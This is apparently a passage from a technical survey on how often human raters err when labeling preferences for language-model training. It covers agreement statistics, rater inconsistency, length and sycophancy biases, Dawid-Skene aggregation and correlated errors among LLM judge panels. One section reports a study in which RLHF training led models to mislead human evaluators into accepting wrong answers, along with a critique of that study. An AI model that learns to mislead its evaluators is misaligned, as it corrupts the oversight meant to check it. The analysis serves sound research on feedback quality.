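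If half of the responses were harmful, the same raters would still agree 90.5% of the time, but chance agreement would fall to 50% and kappa would rise to 0.81. Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters, so comparing it across tasks can mislead. The low kappa for the original mix still reflects a real weakness, since half of the responses each rater marks as harmful in that mix are harmless. When both answers are equally common, kappa equals 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, so random noise multiplies the number of examples needed by 1/κ.

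Raw agreement is often higher than agreement corrected for chance. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) had people record how research papers describe their human annotators. These recorders agreed on 79.2% of answers but scored only 0.585 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that also handles larger groups of raters and missing ratings. Neither corrected statistic accounts for mistakes that raters share, so those mistakes raise both statistics as well as raw agreement.

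### Agreement on recent model outputs

Raters with more expertise and more time don't agree much more often than raters did in 2020. For *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared unlabeled pieces of work, some by models and some by people, on tasks from their own occupations. A comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If each comparison is treated as a two-way choice with one right answer, that rate converts to an accuracy of 82%. Expertise may still have helped, because a long piece of professional work has more merits and faults to weigh than a summary of a Reddit post.

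How often raters agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *RMB* (2024), students agreed on 70% of comparisons when they judged helpfulness and 86% when they judged harmlessness. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgments on each pair of responses and compared each rater with the others. Agreement averaged 67%, but ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 types of instruction. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support on three qualities, and their kappa ranged from 0.80 for "soothe" to 0.40 for "endorse". With only 60 items, the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so the experts might have agreed fairly well on "endorse" or hardly more than by chance.

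Other expert judgments fall in the middle of that range. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.54 between two experts who classified what happened to a claim after a user disputed it. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) reports 0.56 among five raters who judged answers about history, measured with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement differently.

Much higher agreement figures can partly reflect chance. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three specialists reviewed detailed annotations of long records of AI agents at work and agreed 92.6% of the time, a raw figure that isn't corrected for chance. If each specialist had given one particular answer to 95% of the questions, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement.

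*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.967 between nine raters' scores, while Morabito and colleagues found only about 0.30 between raters of their participants' images, messages and acronyms. A correlation doesn't change if one rater scores everything two points lower than another, and it tends to rise when the items differ widely in quality. The formula for two-way choices can't convert it into an error rate.

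| Source | Task | Raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* (2025) | Compare professional work products, 220 tasks | Experts in each occupation | 71% agreement |
| *What Users Cannot See* (2026) | Rate emotional support, 60 items | 2 experts | Kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 on three qualities |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) | Classify replies to users who disagree, 100 responses | 2 experts | Kappa 0.54 |
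| *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) | Judge answers about history, 30 responses | 5 raters | AC1 0.56 |
| *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) | Review annotations of agents' work, 25 long records | 3 specialists | 92.6% agreement |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) | Score 300 responses | 9 raters | Mean correlation 0.967 |
| Morabito and colleagues (2026) | Score work that people made with a model | 3 raters | Rank correlation about 0.30 |

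No single human error rate fits these results. Anyone who needs η for a particular loop has to measure it on that loop's own question and items, preferably several hundred items. With 73% agreement on 100 independent items, the 95% margin is about nine points either way, so the converted accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 90%.

### Checking raters against experts

A disagreement between a rater and an expert doesn't show which of them was wrong, because expert labels contain errors too. On one set of summaries, OpenAI's labelers agreed with its researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If the researchers' choices were treated as the truth, the labelers would have an error rate of 23%, and a researcher checked against a colleague would have one of 27%.

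If the researchers were themselves right only 84% of the time, as their agreement with each other suggests, the formula for unequal raters gives the labelers an accuracy of about 90%. The margins of error are wide enough that both groups could also be right about 87% of the time. The labelers' figure may also be higher because OpenAI kept only those who agreed with the researchers often enough during training.

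A panel of experts gives a better standard, but it makes some comparisons unfair. If every rater is independently right 80% of the time, two of them agree on 68% of items. The majority of five is right 94% of the time, so an equally accurate sixth rater agrees with that majority on about 77% of items. A language model in the sixth rater's place would seem to beat the human raters, despite being no more accurate, if its 77% agreement with the majority were compared with their 68% agreement with each other.

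*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* compares its automated judges with five human raters. The judges' agreement with the majority of the raters scored 0.724, while the raters' agreement with one another scored 0.56. The paper concludes that the judges are at least as consistent as the human raters. *What Users Cannot See* explicitly warns against reading such a gap as a sign that the model outperforms people.

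### When preferences contradict a known reward

A simulator's programmed reward provides a standard for checking human raters that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, used such a reward to check two datasets of human preferences between short recordings of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The preferences contradicted the reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in the other, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

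If these were random errors, η would exceed one half, and a learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements would rank the opposite of the target above the target. Agreement between raters would not reveal the problem, because two independent raters who are each wrong 60% of the time agree on 52% of pairs, and the conversion then gives an accuracy of 60% instead of 40%.

The evidence for such high error rates is weak. Yang and colleagues give the figures in a short appendix paragraph and don't report the number of raters or pairs. With 100 pairs, coin tosses would produce at least 55 contradictions about 18% of the time. The check is also valid only if the reward measures what the raters were judging. Someone watching a short clip may favor a smooth movement even if the simulator rewards something else. A simple count of contradictions also gives a pair with nearly equal rewards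 the same weight as a pair with very different ones.

Some evidence suggests that the preferences were still useful. The learner that Yang and colleagues trained on them scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two tasks, while a competing method scored 4.5 and 14.4. Such scores would be surprising if the preferences mostly pointed away from the goal, although a learner can also pick up good behavior from the recordings themselves. Neither dataset involves language, so the 55% and 60% are not estimates of how often people misjudge a model's responses.

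### Asking the same rater again

Differences of taste between raters can't explain why people contradict their own earlier choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where one response used personal information about them. No outside expert could say which response these users preferred. Ten participants repeated their judgments three days later without seeing their first answers, and they favored the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

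If each person has a fixed preference and errs independently on each occasion, the same conversion applies, and 68% consistency means that an answer matches the preference 80% of the time. This figure is rough because participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as a change. Strong preferences were consistent in 34 of 46 cases and slight ones in 17 of 29. The paper used only the strong preferences to build its model. That is sensible if strong preferences really are more consistent, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

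Raters who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are. *SciArena* (2025), which collects researchers' votes on answers about scientific literature, therefore had experts wait at least two weeks before judging the same examples again, and reports that their preferences remained stable.

Raters can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This is a loose test, since two uniformly random ratings would be that close 52% of the time, but the raters were clearly not guessing. Yet Krippendorff's alpha between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity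 of form.

Raters may disagree because each consistently applies a different standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater would give the same answers whenever a test was repeated, but would be rating informativeness instead of helpfulness.

When no rater judges the same case twice, a dataset can leave the cause of disagreement unknown. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examined doctors' judgments of whether language models' answers to medical questions met set criteria. Exactly two doctors graded 94.1% of cases, so a disagreement in those cases left no majority. Differences between doctors and between criteria accounted for little of the variation, and 81.8% remained unexplained. Because no doctor had judged the same case twice, the analysis couldn't separate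 lasting differences of opinion about particular cases from judgments that would have changed on another day.

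## Testing whether rater errors are random, bounded or adversarial

Collecting more labels makes up for random errors, but may not for errors that cluster on one kind of response. Whoever runs the loop therefore has to find out which kinds of responses raters misjudge, as well as how often they make errors.

Under random classification noise, the error rate is the same for long and short responses, for easy and hard questions, and for every rater. Someone with a sample of verified labels can check this by grouping the labels by one of these features and comparing error rates. Telling a 15% rate from a 30% rate takes about 120 verified labels per group, at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Under an error budget, the running total of wrong labels eventually stops growing. The malicious model is compatible with any pattern of errors, so a pattern is evidence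 against random noise but doesn't prove that anyone is trying to mislead the learner.

Verified labels are expensive, so researchers often look for raters who contradict themselves. If errors are random and independent each time, raters should contradict themselves equally often on every topic.

### Contradictory ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for contradictions in two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for language models' responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a text-similarity model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They report that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

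The PRISM figure is uncertain. A robustness check in the same paper, using the same similarity threshold, gives 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 54.9%. Many of these pairs may not be contradictions, because a person can reasonably score different answers to the same question differently. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses.

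The researchers then kept the 44 cases in which the prompt, response and model were the same, and sorted them into four types.

| Type | Origin of the rating | Example from PRISM | Cases | Recommended handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to give a score | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
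| Measurement artifact | The task goes wrong, for instance because the rater misreads it | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, perhaps not a settled one | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

The first two types come from older research on surveys and decisions. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

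The counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They classified a case as a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference behind it, so it is no surprise that all 18 greetings and similar exchanges were classified this way. They also examined only contradictory cases, so 25 out of 44 does not estimate the share of PRISM ratings that reflect no preference. Still, the individual examples are hard to explain as a stable preference plus a small error.

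### The direction of the inconsistency

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared prompts that made the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 30 points for 5.0% of raters on a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22.2% on a pair about security research, and 24.2% on a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A single error rate for all content would not produce these differences, although the harmless Goldman Sachs questions averaged 6.2 points, which left little room for lower scores.

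The averages better show whether the errors lean in one direction. The two security prompts averaged 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual swings nearly canceled out, as random errors would. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would not remove that gap, because the wording moved scores mostly one way. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably consider one reactor request more alarming than the other.

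In each of four other pairs, the researchers judged one prompt to be clearly worse. Raters reversed that order by more than 15 points in 7.9% of ratings. One rater gave 100 to a request for a scene of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version.

To compare raters with each other, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

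$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many scores drawn at random from the same rater}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. Most raters had an average ratio below 1. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and mean harm score was −0.65. The paper concludes that less consistent raters tend to be more lenient, and that a standard noise model, which assumes errors are scattered evenly around a common value, handles this pattern poorly.

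That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Random errors can also make raters look biased in one direction, because they pull every rater's average toward the middle. If 70% of prompts are harmful, a rater who flips 30% of labels at random marks only 58% as harmful, and so looks both erratic and lenient. The ratio also penalizes raters for distinguishing mild from severe prompts. When a theme contains both, a rater who scores them very differently gets a higher ratio than one who gives every prompt 90. The reactor prompts are better evidence of directional error, because the same raters' scores shifted when the wording changed.

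The researchers also report that removing the inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, but the paper doesn't give a total for these counts, so it's unclear how they relate to the percentage. Removing half of the raters at random would also change some labels near the cutoff, and a comparison with random halves would show how many.

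The change shows that the label can depend on who is rating, whatever the exact number. Because no one knows the true label, the change doesn't establish that the filtered labels are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering improves a trained model.

### When variation is a real preference

Someone who prefers response A to response B in 75% of situations may have a weak preference for A. The target is then a probability, and the 25% of choices that favor B are not errors. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this explanation for many constructed preferences and agree that training on them can be defensible. They reject it when the rater has no preference to express, or when the answer depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as the order of the responses.

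Another objection is that a richer statistical model could give each rater and each item its own error rate. The paper answers that the four types need different remedies, which seems correct but incomplete. A model with rater-specific error rates can give less weight to someone who answers at random, but it cannot fix a confusing question.

The researchers also considered inattention, but found that contradictions persisted among raters who passed attention checks. They couldn't find a way to screen raters in advance, since age, education, politics, psychological measures and other traits of 97 PluriHarms raters explained almost none of the differences in their ratios. A company therefore has to test consistency during the work. The paper's cheapest scheme repeats 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In its worked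 example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. With 20 repeats, the margin of error for a rater who is 80% consistent is still about ±18 points, so the scheme can identify people who answer at random but can't rank the others.

Repeating items will not reveal an ambiguous instruction if the rater reads it the same way every time. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) studied this problem for labels from language models. Suppose an instruction has two readings that give different labels on a share D of inputs, and the labels the learner receives don't depend on which reading was intended. Any answer on a disputed input is wrong under one of the readings, so the learner's error rates under the two readings add up to at least D, and one of them is at least D/2. If a moderation rule doesn't mention sarcasm, and its two readings differ on the 20% of comments that are sarcastic, no number of such labels can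 guarantee an error below 10%. Clarifying the instruction can, because the labels then depend on the intended reading.

Anahtarci tested for this ambiguity in a small language model, Qwen 2.5-3B. The lower limit on the error was positive for one prompt and zero for a paraphrase. The result applies only to that model and those prompts, so extending it to human readers would require separate evidence.

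### Errors that follow content and raters' beliefs

Length is the most familiar feature that sways raters. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human raters picked the output of higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, 16.9 points above chance. The paper estimates that about 66% of this advantage, or about 11 points, is associated with length. Better outputs also tended to be longer, so the raters may have been rewarding quality, and the paper warns against treating the whole estimate as bias.

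*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government service that collects people's choices between language models, regards many effects of length, style and opening words as tendencies of human judgment rather than annotation errors. Whether they are errors depends on the target. A vote for a longer but less accurate answer is wrong if the target is factual accuracy, but not if the target is what users like, which includes their taste for long answers.

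*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) had people recheck labels in Anthropic's published preference data. The researchers used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's performance on chosen test cases, to pick the 100 labels most suspected of favoring longer responses and the 100 most suspected of favoring sycophantic ones. Sycophancy here included excessive apologies and a personal tone. Reviewers judged 47 of the length group mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 labels drawn at random. In the sycophancy group, they judged 55 mislabeled, compared with 33 of 100 drawn at random.

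These gaps are much too large to be chance, but they don't rule out random noise. The method selects labels that conflict with the test cases, so it would also find many errors if raters had made them at random. To show that errors depend on length, reviewers would have to compare error rates on pairs chosen by length, without regard to the label.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that even experts sometimes judge the quality of citations by rules of thumb, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers favored responses with broken links. The paper also found preferences about length and content that differed from those in SciArena's votes on scientific answers, and suggests this is probably because the raters and procedures differed. A correction for length estimated on one dataset may therefore be wrong for another.

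*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how raters read the responses they compared and found no link between reading less of a response and disagreeing more. Skimming could still cause errors, because two raters who both skip the flawed paragraph will agree.

Other errors depend on the rater. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked annotations that an AI system had suggested. They had a weak tendency to leave errors unreported, which saved them work but produced missed failures. Those with more negative attitudes to AI corrected more of the suggestions, including more that were already right, and so produced more false counterexamples. A single error rate for the whole group would hide the difference between these two kinds of error, which matters to the learner.

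Raters' beliefs about a model can also change their choices. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between simulated driving clips, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, some watched the car drive well, some watched it crash, and a control group watched neither. After attention checks and balancing, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crash leaned more toward the cautious clips than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31, which means that in random pairings of one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash gave the more cautious answers 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw good driving.

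Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so we can't tell from the study how far ordinary raters are from either. The study also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. A cautious choice may be correct if the car is unreliable. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters representative examples of current behavior.

Errors might also vary over a working session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit labels for shifts in a rater's state, which working conditions could cause, and treats these shifts as a possibility to investigate. Kearns's result about bursts of error partly addresses this problem, since shuffling the examples handles bursts that are unrelated to the inputs. But if raters always see the hardest items last, the errors are related to the inputs. Randomizing the order before rating starts can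 separate the two, but shuffling afterward can't.

### Errors that grow as the model changes

All of these tests treat the raters' error rate as fixed while the learner improves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured that rate before and after training a model on signals meant to predict human approval. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct, and they could see the model's answer and argument. In the other, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. The raters didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

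| Task and training signal | Raters' error rate, before → after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, signal learned from ratings of that task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, signal learned from general user preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, signal from the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

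The right-hand column shows the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters judged correct, for only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The model's accuracy barely changed. The rise in the false-positive rate was statistically significant in each setting (p = 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049), although the programming result comes from only 10 people. Raters didn't seem to be trying less hard after training, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

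A change of this size would invalidate a plan based on the first measurement. If the programming errors were random, a 31.3% rate would multiply the number of labels needed by about 7, and a 45.7% rate by about 135. At 58.5%, most labels would be wrong, so adding more would make the wrong answer more likely.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how far these results apply to ordinary training. They found that the code for the story task gave the model only a short opening of each story, too little to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward model that scored its answers received none of the story. Training could therefore reward plausible arguments but could hardly reward correct ones. When they supplied full stories, used a newer model and made other changes, training on the general preference signal raised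 accuracy from 49% to 72%.

Their rerun doesn't establish the cause. When they used the newer model but restored the original cuts, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text can't be the whole explanation, then, although Chandna and colleagues attribute the effect entirely to it in one passage. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The measured drop in rater accuracy on those outputs is still valid, but its size is a poor guide to the drop a well-built training process would cause. Anyone running such a process can measure its effect by having raters judge fresh, verified outputs after each round of training, without knowing which version of the model produced them.

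Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately corrupt the feedback used to train a model.

### Which model fits which raters

Random noise is a reasonable approximation when one response is clearly better, the instructions are clear, and raters work independently on items in random order. In one check on the OpenAI summarization data, a majority of three labelers agreed with researchers about as often as independent errors would predict. If harder items merely have higher error rates, Massart noise fits better, provided raters are still right more often than wrong on every kind of item.

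Shortcuts that raters share can break that condition even when the average error rate is low. An audit should therefore sample the suspect kinds of item separately: long responses, unchecked citations, ambiguous instructions and the newest model's outputs.

Errors that change with training resemble the malicious model in one respect, even if no one intends harm, because its adversary also reacts to the learner's current state. But treating every human error as malicious would make most training look hopeless, because the guarantee for malicious noise is too weak at human raters' error rates. Kearns and Li's limit implies that a learner that gives fixed answers can't guarantee an error below β/(1 − β), which is 32% when β = 24.5%. It makes more sense to verify labels where raters share a bias or where the model has changed, and to rely on repetition for the scattered errors that remain.

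### Why a percentage is not a budget

None of these studies suggests that raters stop making mistakes after a fixed number, so the number of errors keeps growing with the number of labels. A guarantee based on an error budget k therefore requires fixing the length of the run first. If a rater errs independently on 2% of items, fewer than one in a thousand runs of 1,000 labels will contain more than 35 errors, so k = 35 is enough for almost all runs of that length. Longer runs need a larger k.

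Correlated errors make even the fixed-length budget unsafe. Suppose that raters label the 1,000 items in ten batches of 100, and that each batch has a 2% chance of being labeled entirely wrong because of a misunderstood instruction. The average error rate is still 2%, but about 18% of runs contain at least one bad batch and therefore at least 100 errors, nearly three times the budget of 35. A budget is safe only when something limits the number of errors, as when someone has verified enough labels in a finished dataset to bound the errors that remain.

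## Pooling the judgments of several fallible raters

When several raters label the same item and err independently, the majority answer is more reliable than any one rater's. If each of three raters has accuracy a, the majority is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a), which is the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. At 75.5%, the accuracy implied by Anthropic's agreement figures, a majority of three is right about 85% of the time and a majority of five about 90%. The gains shrink quickly as more raters are added, with seven raters reaching 93% and 19 needed to pass 99%.

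Hoeffding's inequality gives a general bound. If n raters err independently and each is right with probability a, above one half, then

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \le e^{-2n(a-1/2)^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(a-1/2)^2}$$

raters are enough to keep the error below δ. For an error of 1% at 75.5% accuracy, the bound asks for 36 raters, nearly twice the 19 that an exact calculation gives. It is more useful as a guide to scaling. Halving a rater's lead over a coin toss quadruples the number needed, and at 60% accuracy the bound asks for 231. If each rater is right less than half the time, a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

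### The Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote gives careless and careful raters the same weight and ignores the direction in which each tends to err. Dawid and Skene (1979), who were concerned with errors in patient records, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing the true answers in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980), including Skene, used a maximum-likelihood method to estimate the true fitness of 200 patients from the judgments of ten anaesthetists.

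In the Dawid-Skene model, each item i has a hidden true label, which is k with probability π_k. Each rater j has a confusion matrix θ_j, a table whose entry θ_{j,k,l} is the probability that the rater answers l when the true label is k. Given the true label, the raters answer independently. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the likelihood of all the observed answers y_{ij} in this form:

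$$\Pr(y\mid\theta,\pi)=\prod_i\sum_k \pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}.$$

The product over j is the probability of the raters' answers to one item, given that its true label is k. The sum covers every possible true label, and the outer product covers all items.

Estimating the confusion matrices would be easy with the true labels, and estimating the labels would be easy with the matrices. Expectation-maximization alternates between the two. The expectation step uses the current matrices to calculate the probability that item i has true label k:

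$$T_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m\pi_m\prod_j\theta_{j,m,y_{ij}}}.$$

The maximization step treats those probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates everything else from them:

$$\pi_k=\frac{1}{I}\sum_i T_{ik},\qquad \theta_{j,k,l}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l}T_{ik}}{\sum_i T_{ik}},$$

where I is the number of items. A round never lowers the likelihood, although the process can stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighborhood. Dawid and Skene's abstract describes the algorithm as "slow but sure".

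### One round by hand

Three raters mark 20 responses as good or bad. A is careful, B is careless and errs in both directions, and C is biased toward "bad". The last column shows the result of one round starting from the majority labels.

| A | B | C | Responses | Majority | Probability of "good" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | 4 | good | 100% |
| good | good | bad | 4 | good | 91% |
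| good | bad | good | 2 | good | 100% |
| bad | bad | bad | 6 | bad | 0% |
| bad | good | bad | 3 | bad | 0% |
| good | bad | bad | 1 | bad | 53% |

The majority labels ten responses good and ten bad. A says "bad" on none of the responses labeled good and nine of those labeled bad, B on two and seven, and C on four and all ten. These fractions make up each rater's first confusion matrix.

The last row contains a single response. If it is good, the probability of the three raters' answers is 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.040, where 0.5 is the share of good responses and the other factors are the probabilities of A's, B's and C's answers. If it is bad, the probability is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.035. The model therefore gives a 0.040/0.075 = 53% chance that the response is good, even though B and C both called it bad. C's vote counts for little because C calls so many good responses bad, and B's error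 rates are too high for the two votes together to outweigh A's.

A second round raises the 53% to 66%, and further rounds push it toward 100% while A's estimated error rate falls to zero, though twenty responses are too few to show that A never errs. Pullin and colleagues note that expectation-maximization often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are usually implausible, and they add a prior to prevent this. Their default prior acts roughly like eight earlier items per true label on which the rater was right 60% of the time. With those imaginary items added to the first counts, the disputed response has only a 43% chance of being good, so the majority's answer survives the round. The verdict on this response depends on the prior because there are so few items from which to estimate the raters' error rates.

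With more items, the model can assign a higher probability to a label that most raters rejected. In an example from the lecture *Annotator Reliability & Label Noise (II)* (2025), 80 items are rated by an expert, a biased rater and a spammer who ignores the content. On one item the expert says "positive" and the other two say "negative", and the model gives "positive" a probability of 93%. For raters who have labeled only a few items each, Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of the model that shares information between raters and generally predicts the true labels better than the original.

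### Why the labels can swap

Two raters are too few to identify the model. With two labels, their answers provide three independent frequencies, but the model has five unknowns: the share π of bad items and two error rates for each rater. Three raters provide seven frequencies for seven unknowns. To see how agreement can reveal accuracy, let "bad" be the positive label and let J be a rater's true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, a measure known as Youden's index. If raters err independently given the truth, the covariance between the answers of raters 1 and 2 is π(1 − π)J₁J₂, and therefore

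$$\pi(1-\pi)J_1^2=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(1,2)\,\mathrm{Cov}(1,3)}{\mathrm{Cov}(2,3)}.$$

If a rater's answers covary strongly with those of two others, compared with how strongly the other two covary with each other, that rater must be tracking the truth closely. The way all three raters' answers vary together then determines π, the proportion of items whose true label is positive. Every rater's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) has to differ from zero. A rater who guesses has a J of zero, so the model can't be estimated from a panel of one good rater and two who guess.

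The formula gives J², so the sign of J is lost. Swapping the hidden labels "good" and "bad", along with the rows of every confusion matrix, leaves the likelihood unchanged. The model therefore fits equally well whether the three raters are usually right or usually wrong, and a bad starting point can lead to the reversed answer. Starting from majority vote, or using a prior that favors correct answers, usually avoids this. Both remedies assume that most raters do better than chance, which may not have been true for the robot-hand preferences that contradicted the programmed reward more than half the time.

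A few gold items, whose labels someone has verified, can show which orientation is correct without that assumption. If the correct orientation matches the truth on 85% of items, the reversed one matches on 15%, and a majority of nine randomly chosen gold items would match the reversed one only about 0.6% of the time. The expectation step can also hold the gold labels fixed, so that they help to estimate the error rates. With more than two labels, the gold set should include examples of each.

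### When raters are wrong together

Detecting errors that raters share also requires gold items. Suppose all raters give the same wrong answer on a fraction s of items, perhaps because none of them checks a link, and err independently on the rest. If M_n is the accuracy of a majority of n raters on the rest, the panel's overall accuracy is (1 − s)M_n, which cannot exceed 1 − s. The table keeps each rater's overall accuracy at 75.5% and sets s to 10%.

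| Raters | Majority accuracy, all errors independent | Majority accuracy, 10% of items wrong for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 84.9% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 90.2% | 87.1% |
| 11 | 96.9% | 89.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

The difference is barely visible with three raters, so a small panel that performs about as well as the formula for independent raters predicts could still have a low ceiling on its accuracy. The ceiling can be low even if the raters don't all make the same error. For a large panel drawn from one population, it is the share of items on which a typical member is more likely to be right than wrong.

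Shared errors also make agreement misleading. If the two labels are equally common, five independent raters who are each right 75.5% of the time would be right in 99.6% of their unanimous verdicts. Raters with the same accuracy but the shared errors in the table would be right in only 79%. Dawid-Skene treats that agreement as evidence of skill and overestimates everyone's accuracy. If one rater checks the links, the model counts each correct dissent as an error and gives that person less weight. No method can tell from the votes alone whether a unanimous verdict is right.

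### Panels of language models

Developers often use several language models as judges, hoping they will make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

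The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. A panel of independent judges with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% under independence.

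Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi},$$

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. This is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the panel's. Here φ̄ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes. The first five already provided 1.96, and at that correlation even an unlimited panel couldn't exceed 1/φ̄, or about 2.6.

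Some of this correlation could come from hard or ambiguous items rather than the judges' shared biases. Kohli's simulation of independent judges allowed for three levels of difficulty, which explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. However, it measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may not match what is hard for models. Stronger evidence against this explanation is that the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. In a separate test on RewardBench, where judges choose between two responses and the correct choice is known, it was 1.99.

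Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the highest value, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, about twice as many as the nine models, though Kohli drew those labels from the pooled answers rather than tracking individual people. Newer models may share fewer errors, so the number of independent votes has to be measured again for each panel.

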